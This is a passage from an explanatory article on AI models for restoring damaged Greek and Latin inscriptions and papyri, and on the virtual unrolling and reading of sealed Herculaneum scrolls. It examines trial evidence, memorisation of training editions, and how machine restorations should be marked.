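The condition with parallels alone is especially useful for understanding how historians check suggestions, because any improvement there must come from evidence they could examine for themselves. If they improve only after seeing the predictions, they may have copied them. Google DeepMind reports that the historians did best with both parallels and predictions. The parallels may have helped them judge the predictions, but very good predictions would also explain the result.

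Working alone first also gave the historians a chance to think about the task before Aeneas helped. If they then returned to the same inscription, the second look could easily explain part of the fall from 39% to 21%, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The results table that Google DeepMind describes has no condition in which historians tried again without help.

The historians rated the parallels as useful starting points in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. These are the trial's two best-known figures, and both record the historians' opinions. Some increase in confidence was justified, since their restoration errors fell by nearly half. But the 44% is an average, so it cannot show whether they became more confident about the right answers.

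Suppose a historian restores 100 passages with Aeneas's help and gets 70 right. If the historian's confidence rises for those 70 and falls for the other 30, a reader can use it to decide which restorations to trust. If it rises equally for all 100, the 30 errors will look more secure than before. The average rise in confidence could be much the same in both cases, so researchers would have to report confidence separately for right and wrong restorations to distinguish the two cases.

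The same applies to the praise for the parallels. One participant said they "completely changed my perception of the inscription" and revealed details that made all the difference to restoring and dating it. A misleading parallel might seem as illuminating as a good one, so it would help to know how often the historians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the parallels.

Both trials provide some support for the claim that historians and AI do best together, at least for restoration. But the claim does not hold for every task. The Debrief reports that Aeneas alone dated inscriptions slightly more accurately than the historians did with its help.

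### What the tools add for a trained epigrapher

Evans, who works on ancient history at Macquarie University, thinks Aeneas will greatly speed up the search for parallels and let scholars work outside their usual regions and periods. Evans thinks restoration is probably its least useful function in practice. According to Evans, a restoration by Aeneas is equivalent to a speculative one by a human author and has "an equal capacity to lead the unwary to unsafe conclusions".

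This objection is compatible with the trial results. Historians can restore hidden letters more accurately with Aeneas, but an editor may still have no good reason to print its suggestion for letters that are really lost. The editor needs an argument for that particular gap, which parallels can help provide. A high average score mostly shows that the suggestion is worth considering.

Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, told The Debrief that the historian does much of the work before Aeneas starts, by transcribing the text and estimating the number of missing letters. He gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. It identified the style and approximate date and restored common words, but its proposals for names and numbers were "not even close".

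The test covered only one inscription, but the result makes sense because Roman inscriptions use many set phrases, and the rest of a phrase is predictable once part of it survives. Charles Kuper of the University of Tennessee told The Debrief that these set phrases make the inscriptions a particularly good fit for AI. Names and sums of money are much harder to predict unless they appear elsewhere in the text, and they are often what a historian most wants to know. An epigrapher who already knows the set phrases may therefore gain less from the tool than its average accuracy suggests.

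The Ithaca trial cannot settle this, since neither student was an established specialist. The Aeneas trial did include professors, but an average over all 23 participants does not show how much the most experienced gained. McGovern and colleagues' trial of Apollo Restore provides more direct evidence. They recruited 20 professional scholars, some of whom have published hundreds of texts. In the timed part, epigraphers and papyrologists (specialists in papyri) restored some texts with Apollo Restore and others with only the usual databases.

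Scholars were an average of 1.3 minutes faster per text with the tool, but they were faster on only 11 of 20 texts. If the tool made no difference, they would still be faster on 11 or more texts about 41% of the time by chance, so the trial is weak evidence that the tool saves time.

Three examples are better signs of a gain in quality. One was a tax receipt from Roman Egypt, signed by a man called Germanos, whose name was missing from the place where the issuer should appear. Three of the four scholars who worked on it without Apollo Restore failed to supply the name, while both of those who had the tool supplied it. In the other two examples, none of the four unaided scholars made the accepted restoration, while all four who used the tool did.

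McGovern and colleagues suggest that experts under time pressure overlook clues but quickly recognise the right answer on a short list. That is plausible, and it means that even an experienced editor could use a list to catch something they had missed. But McGovern and colleagues chose these examples to show the tool's value, and in each one Apollo Restore ranked an accepted restoration first, so the scholars would have succeeded by copying it. The examples do not show how the scholars would have responded to a convincing wrong answer.

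Two epigraphers judged 11 of Apollo Restore's 15 restorations correct or plausible and the other four incorrect or unlikely. Evaluators also found that it favoured wording more typical of papyri than of inscriptions. One restoration treated a word as meaning bedding, although the inscription was about street paving. Someone who knows both kinds of text can catch this kind of error, but a student who mainly reads papyri might miss it.

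In the same study, McGovern and colleagues report that experts judged Apollo Restore at least as good as human restorations in 77% of cases. That figure comes from papyri, and it automatically includes the 63% of cases in which Apollo Restore's first choice matched the published edition. The experts compared the two versions blind only in the remaining cases. Of these, they judged the editor's version more plausible in 55%, Apollo Restore's more plausible in 16%, and the two equally plausible in 21%.

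### Specialised and general-purpose models

Historians increasingly have access to general-purpose models, but they may still need specialised ones. *Ithaca Revisited* (Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) compared Ithaca with OpenAI's GPT-5. Ithaca did substantially better, even though it was more than three years older and GPT-5's prompt included relevant examples retrieved to help it.

Locaputo and colleagues also studied how Ithaca's performance varies with the size and position of the gap and with the inscription's origin and subject. This breakdown could help a checker more than a single accuracy figure, because it shows which suggestions deserve extra suspicion.

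OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5, including GPT-6 Astra, which solved the Marmont cipher. McGovern and colleagues tested two models somewhat newer than GPT-5 on 200 gaps of up to 20 letters in papyri, but those models have also been superseded.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy, gap length given | Top-1 accuracy, length not given |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Restore | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
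| GPT-5.1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |

Part of the explanation may be that general models usually process text in fragments of several letters, whereas epigraphers measure gaps in single letters. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland designed Stoicheia to work letter by letter for this reason. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Apollo Restore also works with fragments, and McGovern and colleagues found that restorations from the best general models did fit the stated length. Apollo Restore's additional training on about 600 million words of Greek probably matters more.

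Newer general models may well have narrowed the gap. Their success with ciphers is only weak evidence of this, because a model cannot check a restored word against the rest of the text the way it can check a cipher key.

Historians can also use specialised and general-purpose models together. In July, Durham University (2026) announced a tool that connects Ithaca and Aeneas to Google's Gemini, so historians can ask questions in ordinary language without writing code. The demonstrations include a Latin tablet from Bath, an altar from Mainz and damaged tablets from Dodona in Greece. Google DeepMind presents the specialised models as a way to ground Gemini's answers in evidence.

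This should make Gemini more reliable on inscriptions, but it gives the historian one more thing to check. Gemini might leave out a lower-ranked restoration or describe a tentative suggestion as settled. The historian can catch such errors by comparing Gemini's answer with the original list of suggestions and parallels. The comparison is quick and needs no special knowledge of Greek or Latin, unlike deciding whether the first suggestion is right.

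## Restoring text when no known answer survives

Editors need help restoring lost text, but the trials with historians used surviving text that had been hidden. A model's success with hidden text gives some indication of how well it will restore lost text, but the real task is usually harder, and nobody can check the results against the original.

### Hidden letters and lost ones

*Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,184 Latin documents that notaries in Bologna wrote between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries. Palaeographers had recorded about 6,200 damaged places in these documents. The palaeographers had restored the text in half of them, estimated only the number of missing letters in 43%, and could not estimate even that in the other 7%.

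Zhang and colleagues scored their models on surviving letters that they had hidden, not on any of these gaps, because nobody can guarantee that a palaeographer's restoration matches the original word for word. This also avoided a bias, because palaeographers restore the gaps they find easiest. In the Bologna documents, the restored gaps have a median length of six characters, compared with nine for the gaps the palaeographers measured but left blank.

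Hiding letters makes the task easier in another way, because the researchers know exactly how many they hid. Aeneas, retrained on the Bologna documents, gave the right text as its first choice for 50.7% of the gaps when given their length and 24.1% when not. For gaps of more than seven characters, its accuracy was 29.1% with the length and 6.1% without it. With the length given, Aeneas correctly restored 68% of the gaps in the opening formulas but only 41% of those in the notaries' summary notes, which have a much more varied vocabulary.

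When most of the gaps in a test are short, a model can look much better than it would be on difficult cases. In the test data for Apollo Restore, about 69% of the gaps are one to three letters long, according to McGovern and colleagues. A model that restored 90% of those gaps and only 10% of the longer ones would score 65% overall. If every length from one to 20 letters counted equally, the same model would score 22%.

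The effect on real models is smaller but still large. On documentary papyri, such as receipts, letters and contracts, Apollo Restore's first choice was right for 60.3% of gaps of up to ten letters in their natural mix, but only 43.2% when lengths from one to 20 letters were weighted equally. With the same change, an older papyrus model's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 15.5%. Both that model and Ithaca had close to zero accuracy on gaps longer than roughly eight to 14 letters.

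The average over the natural mix of gap lengths is better for predicting how many gaps in a typical papyrus a model would restore correctly. But editors can usually fill two-letter gaps themselves, so the equally weighted average is a better guide to how much the model would help them.

Equal weighting still relies on a correct measurement of the gap. Gaps in papyrus are hard to measure because a scribe could squeeze ten letters into a space that looks big enough for four. McGovern and colleagues therefore trained Apollo Restore with some deliberately wrong lengths. In a test where every length was wrong, its score on documentary papyri fell from 43.2% to 36.4%, so a bad measurement does some harm but does not ruin the result.

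Better models will not remove all of the difficulty, because the surviving words may not contain enough information for a person or a model to identify the lost one. *Lacunae in Verse Inscriptions* (2015) quotes the Harvard epigrapher Sterling Dow, who wrote about damaged poems on stone in 1951. He thought some certainty was possible where a gap is short and measurable and part of the word survives. But if one whole noun or verb is missing, the scholar has to "compose verse identical with" the poet's.

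### What would settle a restoration

The best evidence for checking a restoration is the missing piece of the inscription itself. In *Conventions in Editing*, Dow (1969) describes how joining fragments corrected one of his own restorations. He had restored 14 whole lines of an Athenian inscription to work out how tall the slab had been. Fragments that others published later suggested that his text was two lines too long. In 1962 he found joins that linked all the fragments through 61 lines, and these confirmed the mistake. The original had left out some of the usual phrases.

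A model would probably have made the same mistake, since most of the parallels contain those phrases. Joins like this also allow researchers to test models fairly. They could run a model on the text as it stood before the join and score it on the newly recovered letters, provided the model was trained before anyone published them. The sample would be small, but the gaps would be real and their answers known.

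A second copy can be nearly as good as a joining fragment. A Bologna notary drew up a short draft of each deed before writing the full version, and for a donation of 1132 both survive. They name the same six witnesses, so an editor could use either to restore a lost name in the other. The full deed also sets a penalty of 30 pounds for breaking the agreement, but the draft mentions a penalty without giving the amount, so an editor could not use it to restore the sum if that were missing from the deed.

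Better imaging can recover letters that are worn or faded, as it did for the Egesta decree, but not letters on a piece that has broken off. For those, an editor may, with luck, find a transcription by someone who saw the object before it was damaged. Neither option is available for most gaps, so editors rely on parallels in other texts, but many of those parallels have been restored too.

### "History from square brackets"

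Editors print restorations in square brackets. In 1989 the historian Ernst Badian called the practice of treating them as evidence "history from square brackets". In *Alexander and Philippi*, Badian (1993) defends his argument against the historian N. G. L. Hammond. They disagreed about a badly broken inscription from Philippi in northern Greece, which records Alexander the Great's decisions about the city's land.

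In one inscription, a gap precedes what is left of Alexander's name. Hammond accepted the restoration "to King" there, called it "almost certain", and used it as evidence that official texts gave Alexander the title early in his reign. Badian objected that all the evidence for this claim came from bracketed text, which editors had supplied. He did not say the claim was false, and he acknowledged that a new inscription might confirm it tomorrow.

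Badian compared Hammond's reasoning to a conjuror's forced card. Hammond had assumed that "to" must be the first word in the gap and that a description of Alexander must fill the rest, which made "king" almost inevitable. But "to" could equally come right before Alexander's name, with something else filling the earlier space. Badian offered his own restorations only to show that alternatives existed.

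A model can learn the same kind of error from its training data. Ithaca's training data includes editors' restorations, which Assael and colleagues kept to have more text. Suppose a phrase survives complete on 20 stones, 12 with "alliance" and eight with "assembly". On another 20 stones the word is lost, and the editors sensibly print "alliance" each time.

The printed texts now have "alliance" 32 times and "assembly" eight times. A model trained on them would learn that "alliance" is right 80% of the time, although the figure among the surviving words is only 60%. If the lost words followed the same pattern as the surviving ones, about eight of the 20 restorations are wrong, even though each was the best guess available.

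Assael and colleagues cite Badian's phrase, but again answer that Ithaca only makes suggestions. They add that the conjectures in its training data are plausible restorations that experts have accepted, which is what Ithaca is meant to produce.

Calling Ithaca's suggestions hypotheses answers the charge that it passes off conjecture as fact. It does not solve the problem of the 32 stones, where each restoration is plausible but together they distort the frequencies. Ithaca ranks its suggestions by probability, and those probabilities can be partly based on earlier guesses. A historian who sees 80% next to "alliance" cannot know that the stones themselves support only 60%.

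Researchers could measure how much earlier editors' restorations affect a model's suggestions by training a second model with all restored letters removed and comparing the two rankings. The second model would probably be less accurate on hidden letters because it would have less text to learn from. But where the two disagreed, the historian would know that the suggestion depended on earlier editors.

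The circularity is worse if the model has read an edition of the very text it is restoring. Say an editor's reading has an even chance of being right. A model that has never seen the edition proposes the same reading 60% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Agreement then raises the chance that the editor is right from 50% to 86%. If there is also a chance *m* that the model is simply repeating the edition, agreement multiplies the odds in the editor's favour by:

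(*m* + 0.6(1 − *m*)) / (*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*))

Agreement raises the chance to only 59% at *m* = 0.5 and 51% at *m* = 0.9. So even a moderate suspicion that the model has memorised the edition removes most of the value of its agreement.

### Stoicheia: choosing a model that has not read the text

For Ithaca, the suspicion is often justified. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland point out that scholars can safely use it on unedited inscriptions and on the fifth of its collection that its developers held out of training. For the other 80%, any alternative it proposes to an editor's restoration is influenced by that restoration. The problem is worse with general-purpose models, because their developers rarely disclose what they were trained on.

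Stoicheia deals with this by offering a choice of models. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland first trained a base model on Greek literature, without inscriptions or papyri. They then trained ten versions of it on inscriptions and papyri, each leaving out those whose catalogue number ends in a particular digit. An editor working on an inscription whose number ends in 7 can use the version that was not trained on it. Ten more models each leave out some literary works, along with any other editions and quotations of those works that software could find.

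The editor loses very little accuracy by doing this. The ten versions restored an average of 73.3% of hidden gaps in inscriptions they had not seen, about the same as the 74.5% that one of them scored on Ithaca's test split.

The guarantee covers only the exact wording. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland note that a model's training data may still include a commentary, a dictionary entry or a paraphrase of the passage. Leaving out one stone also doesn't remove the restorations on all the others. In the example above, the training data without one of the damaged stones would still contain "alliance" 31 times and "assembly" eight times. The model could easily reproduce the editor's habits even though it could not copy the editor's answer for that stone.

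Testing on new discoveries is a simpler safeguard against memorisation. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also tested the systems on six inscriptions that scholars edited after all the systems' training data had been collected. The table gives the share of gaps where each system's first choice was right.

| System | Ithaca's test split (3,000 gaps) | Six recently edited inscriptions (4,111 gaps) |
|---|---|---|
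| Ithaca | 63.0% | 48.4% |
| Aeneas, Greek version | 64.0% | 53.0% |
| Stoicheia | 74.5% | 64.4% |

The drop of 10 to 15 points is not good evidence of memorisation, because the two tests used different documents, and the researchers made the gaps and standardised the text differently in each. The systems had not been trained on the inscriptions in the first test either. The scores are comparable only within a column.

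The second test has many gaps but few inscriptions, so a system can gain hundreds of correct answers by restoring the formulas in just one of them well. Stoicheia did better than Ithaca on all six inscriptions and better than Aeneas on five. If Stoicheia and Aeneas were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Stoicheia is probably the better model, but six inscriptions are too few to show by how much.

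An editor also needs to know which of Stoicheia's suggestions to trust. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland acknowledge, "We always answer, and we do not say how sure we are." For 100 gaps like those in Ithaca's test split, the editor would know that about 25 first choices were wrong, but not which ones.

Researchers could improve on this by *calibrating* the model, which means checking that suggestions it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. They could do this with known letters hidden from the model, though the ratings might still be too high for real gaps. They could also let the model decline to answer. Apollo Restore sometimes returns nothing when it has no gap length and all its candidates fall below a probability threshold. Some evaluators considered this a limitation, but an editor may find an empty result more useful than a bad guess.

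### Apollo Restore: agreement with editors and expert opinion

McGovern and colleagues tested their model on real lacunae by comparing its output with the editors' published restorations. They call these restorations a "silver label", meaning a reference that may itself be wrong.

| Texts | Hidden letters restored correctly, first choice | Real lacunae: first choice matches the editor | Real lacunae: editor's reading in the top 20 |
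|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary papyri | 43.2% | 63.0% | 85.9% |
| Literary papyri | 17.5% | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| Inscriptions | 24.8% | 47.8% | 74.7% |

Apollo Restore matches the editors on real lacunae far more often than it recovers hidden letters, although the real ones should be harder. Much of the difference arises because the first column gives equal weight to all lengths up to 20 letters, whereas most gaps that editors restore are very short. Editors also tend to restore predictable text, which is easier for a model too. The model was also given the exact length of each gap. For a real gap, this is presumably the length of the editor's own restoration, which would steer the model towards the editor's reading.

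Some of the agreement could also arise because Apollo Restore had already seen the editors' restorations. McGovern and colleagues write that it never sees scholarly restorations during training. They seem to mean that it never has to predict them, because they also describe filling in the editors' restorations to make a clean text and then hiding other letters in it. They kept the test documents out of this training, but they built Apollo Restore from Mistral Small, a general model that may already have been trained on editions published online.

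The first edition of an inscription from Messene in southern Greece, published in 1991, has a gap where Apollo Restore supplied two of the three categories of competition that the text mentions. A new edition in 2012 had already reached the same conclusion. The match is impressive independent confirmation if the 2012 edition was not in the model's training data, but it adds almost nothing if it was.

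The 77% of cases in which experts judged Apollo Restore at least as good as human restorations depends heavily on agreement with editors. McGovern and colleagues counted every match on documentary papyri as a success. Where the two versions differed, the experts compared them without knowing which was which, and judged the model's as good or better in 36.7% of cases:

63.0% + 37.0% × 36.7% = 76.6%

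The same calculation for inscriptions gives 67%. There is no figure for literary papyri, because only one expert returned answers for them.

Hiding the source of each restoration was a good precaution because experts might otherwise have favoured a colleague or marked down a machine. But the experts had only the surviving text and their own knowledge to judge by, so they could say which restoration was more plausible but not which was true, a limitation that McGovern and colleagues acknowledge. The model and the editor may also both be wrong where they agree, and those cases are included as successes in the 77%.

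Zhang and colleagues' work shows that wrong restorations can still be plausible. They asked a palaeographer to review wrong restorations of hidden text in five of the Bologna documents and mark those that were acceptable in both grammar and context. In one deed of exchange, the people granting a piece of land promise that they and their heirs will defend the recipients' right to it. Most of the word for "heirs" was hidden. The models also suggested "successors" and "brothers", and the palaeographer found both perfectly acceptable.

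Measuring the gap would rule out "successors", which needs ten letters where only six are missing. "Brothers" fits exactly, but a historian who relied on it would be mistaken about who had to keep the promise.

The palaeographer accepted between 13% and 25% of the wrong restorations, depending on the model and whether it was given the length of the gap. Combining these rates with the models' overall accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many plausible suggestions are wrong. This estimate assumes that a palaeographer would also accept every correct suggestion and the rates from five documents apply to first choices in the whole test set.

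| Model | Length of gap | First choice right | Wrong but plausible | Share of plausible suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeneas | Known | 50.7% | 6.6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | Known | 26.4% | 17.4% | 40% |
| Aeneas | Unknown | 24.1% | 11.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | 23.9% | 19.0% | 44% |

The errors of DeepSeek, a general-purpose model, were plausible more often than those of Aeneas. When the length of the missing text is known, a palaeographer who accepted every plausible restoration would be wrong about one time in nine with Aeneas and two times in five with DeepSeek. The same standard of checking therefore gives very different results with different models.

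Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores underestimate the models, because some of the models' errors are still useful hypotheses. That is fair if the aim is to give a scholar ideas. But a scholar who wants to find out what a document said will not catch a plausible error, which makes it worse than an obvious one.

McGovern and colleagues could measure this in a future blind study by including some gaps made by hiding surviving text. The experts would then sometimes choose between the true reading and a model's wrong one without knowing it. How often they picked the wrong one would show how much weight to give their preferences on gaps where the original is lost.

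### Marking what is restored, and by whom

Readers can allow for doubtful restorations only if the edition marks them. Most editors of inscriptions and papyri use the Leiden Conventions, which scholars agreed on in 1931. Square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has restored. Dots or a number in brackets stand for lost letters that the editor has not restored, as in *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to IRT2009, an online collection of inscriptions from Roman Libya. A dot under a letter means that the traces could belong to more than one letter.

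Dow wanted editors to look only at the letter itself, not its context, when deciding whether to mark it with a dot as uncertain. If an editor leaves out the dot because only one word makes sense, the reader will mistake an inference for an observation. The same problem affects a model's input, since a wrongly read letter beside a gap can lead the model to the wrong restoration.

The brackets around restored text do not show how sure the editor is. Some editors put only certain restorations in them, while others have filled long gaps with wording that gives only the likely sense. Dow objected to one such restoration in an Athenian decree of 425/4 BC about the tribute that allied cities paid. The restoration created a board of lawmakers otherwise unknown at that date, with the power to summon a court, and readers had no warning except the brackets. He thought that restorations like this exert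 "a tyranny over the mind". They can also make readers too sceptical. Dow mentions a historian who had come to accept "only what is on the stone", which means rejecting even the certain restorations.

EpiDoc is a standard for encoding ancient texts in computer files. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration* (2026) explains that editors put restored text in an element called "supplied" and give the reason as "lost". If a restoration is tentative, they can add that their certainty is low. Other pages of the guidelines cover text taken from a second copy, text that an earlier editor saw and wording offered only as an example.

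| What the editor means | Common printed form | What the EpiDoc file records |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and restored | [abc] | reason="lost" |
| Lost and restored tentatively | [?abc] or [abc(?)] | reason="lost", cert="low" |
| Restored from a second copy | abc, underlined | evidence="parallel" |
| Seen by an earlier editor, now lost | abc, underlined | evidence="previouseditor" |
| An example of possible wording | [(e.g.) abc] | a note inside the restored text |

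The printed forms lose some of this. Most styles use the same underlining for text from a second copy and text that an earlier editor saw, though these are different kinds of evidence. A reader has to open the file to tell which it is.

The file can also record who proposed the restoration. The Text Encoding Initiative's *Supplied text*, part of the standard on which EpiDoc is based, describes a "resp" attribute for the person responsible for a conjecture. henze-digital's *supplied (hendiAll)* defines the attribute more loosely as the "agency responsible", which could include software.

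All of this is lost when someone copies the text without its brackets. Dow gives the example of a 1909 German encyclopaedia article on Athenian officials, which quoted two inscriptions without brackets as evidence that the overseers of the courts were elected. Every letter of the word "elected" except the last was a restoration, and the article cited in support an editor who had explicitly rejected that restoration. Dow thought the overseers probably were elected, but there was no specific evidence for it.

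Training a model on restored text without marking the restorations has the same effect on thousands of inscriptions at once. If editors then print the model's suggestions in ordinary brackets, the next model will learn from those too. In the example of the 40 stones, restoring ten more damaged stones with the model's first choice would raise the share of "alliance" from 80% to 84% without any new evidence.

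Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that a model's fluent Greek can acquire "unearned authority" if editors adopt it without an independent argument. They are somewhat reassured that scholars have dealt with conjectures and forgeries since antiquity. But scholars usually know whose conjecture they are reading and can judge it by that person's record. McGovern and colleagues say that editors should label generated restorations as machine-proposed in their editions.

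A useful label would name the model and its version, the gap length it was given, the rank of the accepted suggestion and the editor who accepted it. Developers could then leave labelled restorations out of their training data, and other editors could see where agreement is not independent. If two editors restore "alliance" in different inscriptions because the same model suggested it, a reader who sees only the brackets will think the editors reached the same conclusion separately.

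## Reading the sealed Herculaneum scrolls

Papyrologists read a sealed Herculaneum scroll from an image in which a trained model has marked where the ink probably is. They cannot see the letters themselves, whereas an editor restoring a gap in an inscription can see the letters on either side of it. Papyrologists can check much of the image against the X-ray scan it was made from, but the scan cannot help where the papyrus is missing.

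The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa with a large library and turned its papyrus rolls to carbon. People have tried to open the rolls by hand since the eighteenth century and have badly damaged many. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 388 unopened items that may still contain substantial continuous text, and reports the first virtual unrolling of everything that survives of one roll, P.Herc. 1667. Much of the method came from the Vesuvius Challenge, an open contest that has paid prizes since 2023 for software that helps read the scrolls.

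### From X-rays to Greek letters

The team scans a roll at a particle accelerator in Grenoble and reconstructs it as a block of cubes called voxels, each 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre across. The scan shows the layers of papyrus, at least where they are not crushed together, but it often doesn't show the ink, because ink and charred papyrus are both mostly carbon.

The next step is tracing. A network marks the voxels that probably belong to the written side of the sheet, and software fits a mesh of small four-sided cells through them. Annotators then correct the mesh by hand. The worst error at this step is a *sheet switch*, where the mesh leaves one layer of the roll and continues along the next. The ink is still real, but the lines join pieces of text from different parts of the book.

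Software flattens the mesh with as little stretching as possible and samples the scan at 65 depths around it. Every point in the flat image can be traced to its position in the scan, so anyone who doubts a letter can find where it came from. A second network estimates where there is ink in small blocks of the flattened scan, and papyrologists transcribe the result.

| Step | Error it can introduce | Who can notice it |
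|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Blur that hides thin layers or faint ink | Imaging specialists, by comparing test scans |
| Tracing | A jump to another layer, or two layers merged into one | Annotators, by viewing the mesh inside the scan; papyrologists, if letters break off or lines stop making sense |
| Flattening | Stretched letters or misplaced pieces | Annotators, and papyrologists who know the scribe's letter shapes |
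| Ink detection | Missing strokes or invented ones | Anyone, if the ink is visible in the scan; otherwise only people who test the detector on known ink |
| Transcription | A misread letter or a wrong word division | Another papyrologist with the same image |

Tracing takes the most labour. *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting* (2025) explains that it is difficult to tell where the surface runs in crushed rolls. Before manual correction, the overlap between the network's surface and the annotators' tracings was only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly because a tiny shift greatly lowers the score for such a thin sheet, and partly because the tracings were approximate. Annotators spent about 25 hours on each of 31 turns of P.Herc. 1667, or roughly 775 hours in all.

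Poor tracing also reduces how much text can be recovered. The Vesuvius Challenge's *Awarding the amazing autosegmentation work from 2024* reports that, in a blind review, papyrologists recovered less text from two automated tracings than from a surface that people had traced by hand. The rules for the contest's 2027 prize, in the Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes*, allow at most eight hours of human input for unrolling a scroll, about 1% of the time spent on P.Herc. 1667. Reviewers will therefore rely more on checking the finished sheet, for example by seeing whether the horizontal papyrus fibres continue across it without a break.

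### How a detector could draw letters that are not there

If an ink detector took in whole words, it could learn what Greek writing looks like and complete a word from a few faint strokes. The main safeguard is to limit the detector to areas too small for this. The detector for P.Herc. 1667 works on squares about 0.6 mm wide. The surviving roll is 8 cm tall and has up to 12 lines in a column, so each square spans about a tenth of the distance between lines. Letters appear only when software combines many of these predictions.

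A small window protects against invented words much better than against invented strokes, and one stroke can change a reading. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes a passage that several contestants had recovered as far as the letters *todiauto*. For almost a month the papyrologists could not agree on what came next. The traces looked like a mu or a nu until a clearer image from another team showed a diagonal stroke, which meant they were an alpha and an iota.

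The passage probably contains the phrase "that which is in itself desirable", which has parallels in Aristotle and Sextus Empiricus. These parallels support the reading, but they would also have made a false stroke in the same place more convincing. The stroke itself is better evidence because it matches the one in an alpha a few letters earlier.

False letters can also come from the training labels. The safest labels come from fragments opened long ago, because an infrared photograph shows where their ink is. Angelotti and colleagues began with three such fragments from other rolls. The inside of a sealed scroll can't be photographed this way, so labels there start as strokes that people mark by hand, as the Vesuvius Challenge explains in its data notes.

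Annotators then add *pseudo-labels*, which are the model predictions that an expert found convincing. For P.Herc. 1667, the team did this five times on three columns. If the expert tends to keep marks that look like letters, the next model will learn the expert's expectations along with the ink.

A model can also memorise its labels. If someone traces an alpha over a doubtful smudge and trains a network on it, the network may draw a clear alpha there, and the new image will seem to confirm the original reading. The contest now forbids overlap between the regions used for training and those submitted as results. It also accepts larger windows if entrants show that their method works on text kept out of training.

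In a test of this kind, Angelotti and colleagues trained five models on successive sets of labels from one piece of the roll and applied them to a column that none had been trained on. More text became visible with each model. The researchers had no reference labels for that column, so they could judge the result only by eye and could not count false strokes.

Readable Greek in an unlabelled column is still strong evidence that the detected ink is real. The detector does not use Greek vocabulary or grammar, so false strokes would be very unlikely to form several lines of meaningful text. As with a cipher key, though, the evidence is much stronger for the passage as a whole than for any one letter.

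### How the Vesuvius Challenge judged its 2023 prize

The first test came in October 2023, when the contest announced that a student, Luke Farritor, had found the word *porphyras* ("purple") in the sealed scroll P.Herc. Paris. 4. Papyrologists independently marked the same 13 letters, with varying confidence, according to the Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023).

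A second contestant, Youssef Nader, found the word with a different method. This was useful support, but he had seen Farritor's early results and chosen the same area. He also traced suspected letter shapes to use as labels, and eventually stopped training on the opened fragments, which had supplied the only labels based on ink visible in photographs.

The $700,000 main prize required much more text. The Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)* required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15% missing or illegible, so each passage needed at least 119 legible characters, or 476 in total. Papyrologists had to identify each letter from its shape alone, without guessing the word. The rules also strongly discouraged detection windows wider than 0.5 mm.

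A technical team first tried to reproduce each result from the entrant's code. Papyrologists then reviewed 15 columns of text in anonymised entries. Working independently, each recovered more text from the same entry than from any other. In February 2024 the Vesuvius Challenge (2024) awarded the prize to the team behind that entry, Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger. Their entry had the four required passages and 11 more columns, over 2,000 characters in all, from about 5% of the scroll.

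Anonymous entries and letter-by-letter scoring were good precautions. But the papyrologists had no known text to check the entries against, so their scores measured how much they could read, not how much of it was correct. A detector that drew clear but false strokes might have scored well. The main protections against that were the technical review and the agreement between the winners' three types of model and between rival entries.

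That agreement was good evidence about the ink but little evidence about the tracing. All the contestants had worked on surfaces that the organisers traced and released, so a sheet switch would have appeared in every entry. Schilliger's software provided a partial check by retracing some known areas, where the same ink appeared.

A 2026 rescan of the scroll by Angelotti and colleagues, with voxels less than a third as wide, provided a better test. Ink was now visible as bright deposits on the papyrus, and it matched the 2023 text "one-to-one", according to the Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026).

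The network that marked these deposits learned partly from people's annotations of flattened images, so its agreement with the earlier text is not fully independent confirmation. But the deposits exist independently of those annotations, and the scan is public, so a sceptic can look for a particular stroke without using any detector.

### P.Herc. 1667: what papyrologists read in 2026

P.Herc. 1667 is the core of a roll that people tried to open in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s. It is 8 cm tall, while a complete roll would have been 19–24 cm. The papyrologists found about 860 square centimetres of preserved writing surface, with the lower parts of 22 columns. About 33 square centimetres, or 4%, has traces of ink that they could not securely decipher. For the first four columns, the edition prints only the word "traces".

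The contest announced that it had read the scroll "in full", while a CNN report, CP24's *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered with help* (2026), called it "partially deciphered". Both descriptions are defensible. Angelotti and colleagues use "in full" to mean that papyrologists examined all the surviving writing surface, but more than half the height of every column is missing.

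The text is about ethics and is probably Stoic. It discusses natural impulses and moral progress. What appears to be the last column names Aristocreon, the nephew and pupil of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. Nobody has found the title or the author's name.

Nine papyrologists produced the transcription, and they used no AI tools to read, interpret or translate the Greek. They accepted a reading only if it met three conditions:

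- The traced surface lay tightly on the papyrus layer in the scan.
- The letter shapes stayed the same when the team repeated the rendering or the ink detection.
- Other papyrologists endorsed the reading independently, or the group reached a consensus.

The first condition deals directly with sheet switches. The second is weaker, because a network that has learned to identify ink incorrectly may repeat the mistake on every run. The third combines independent endorsement with consensus reached in discussion, though independent endorsement is better evidence.

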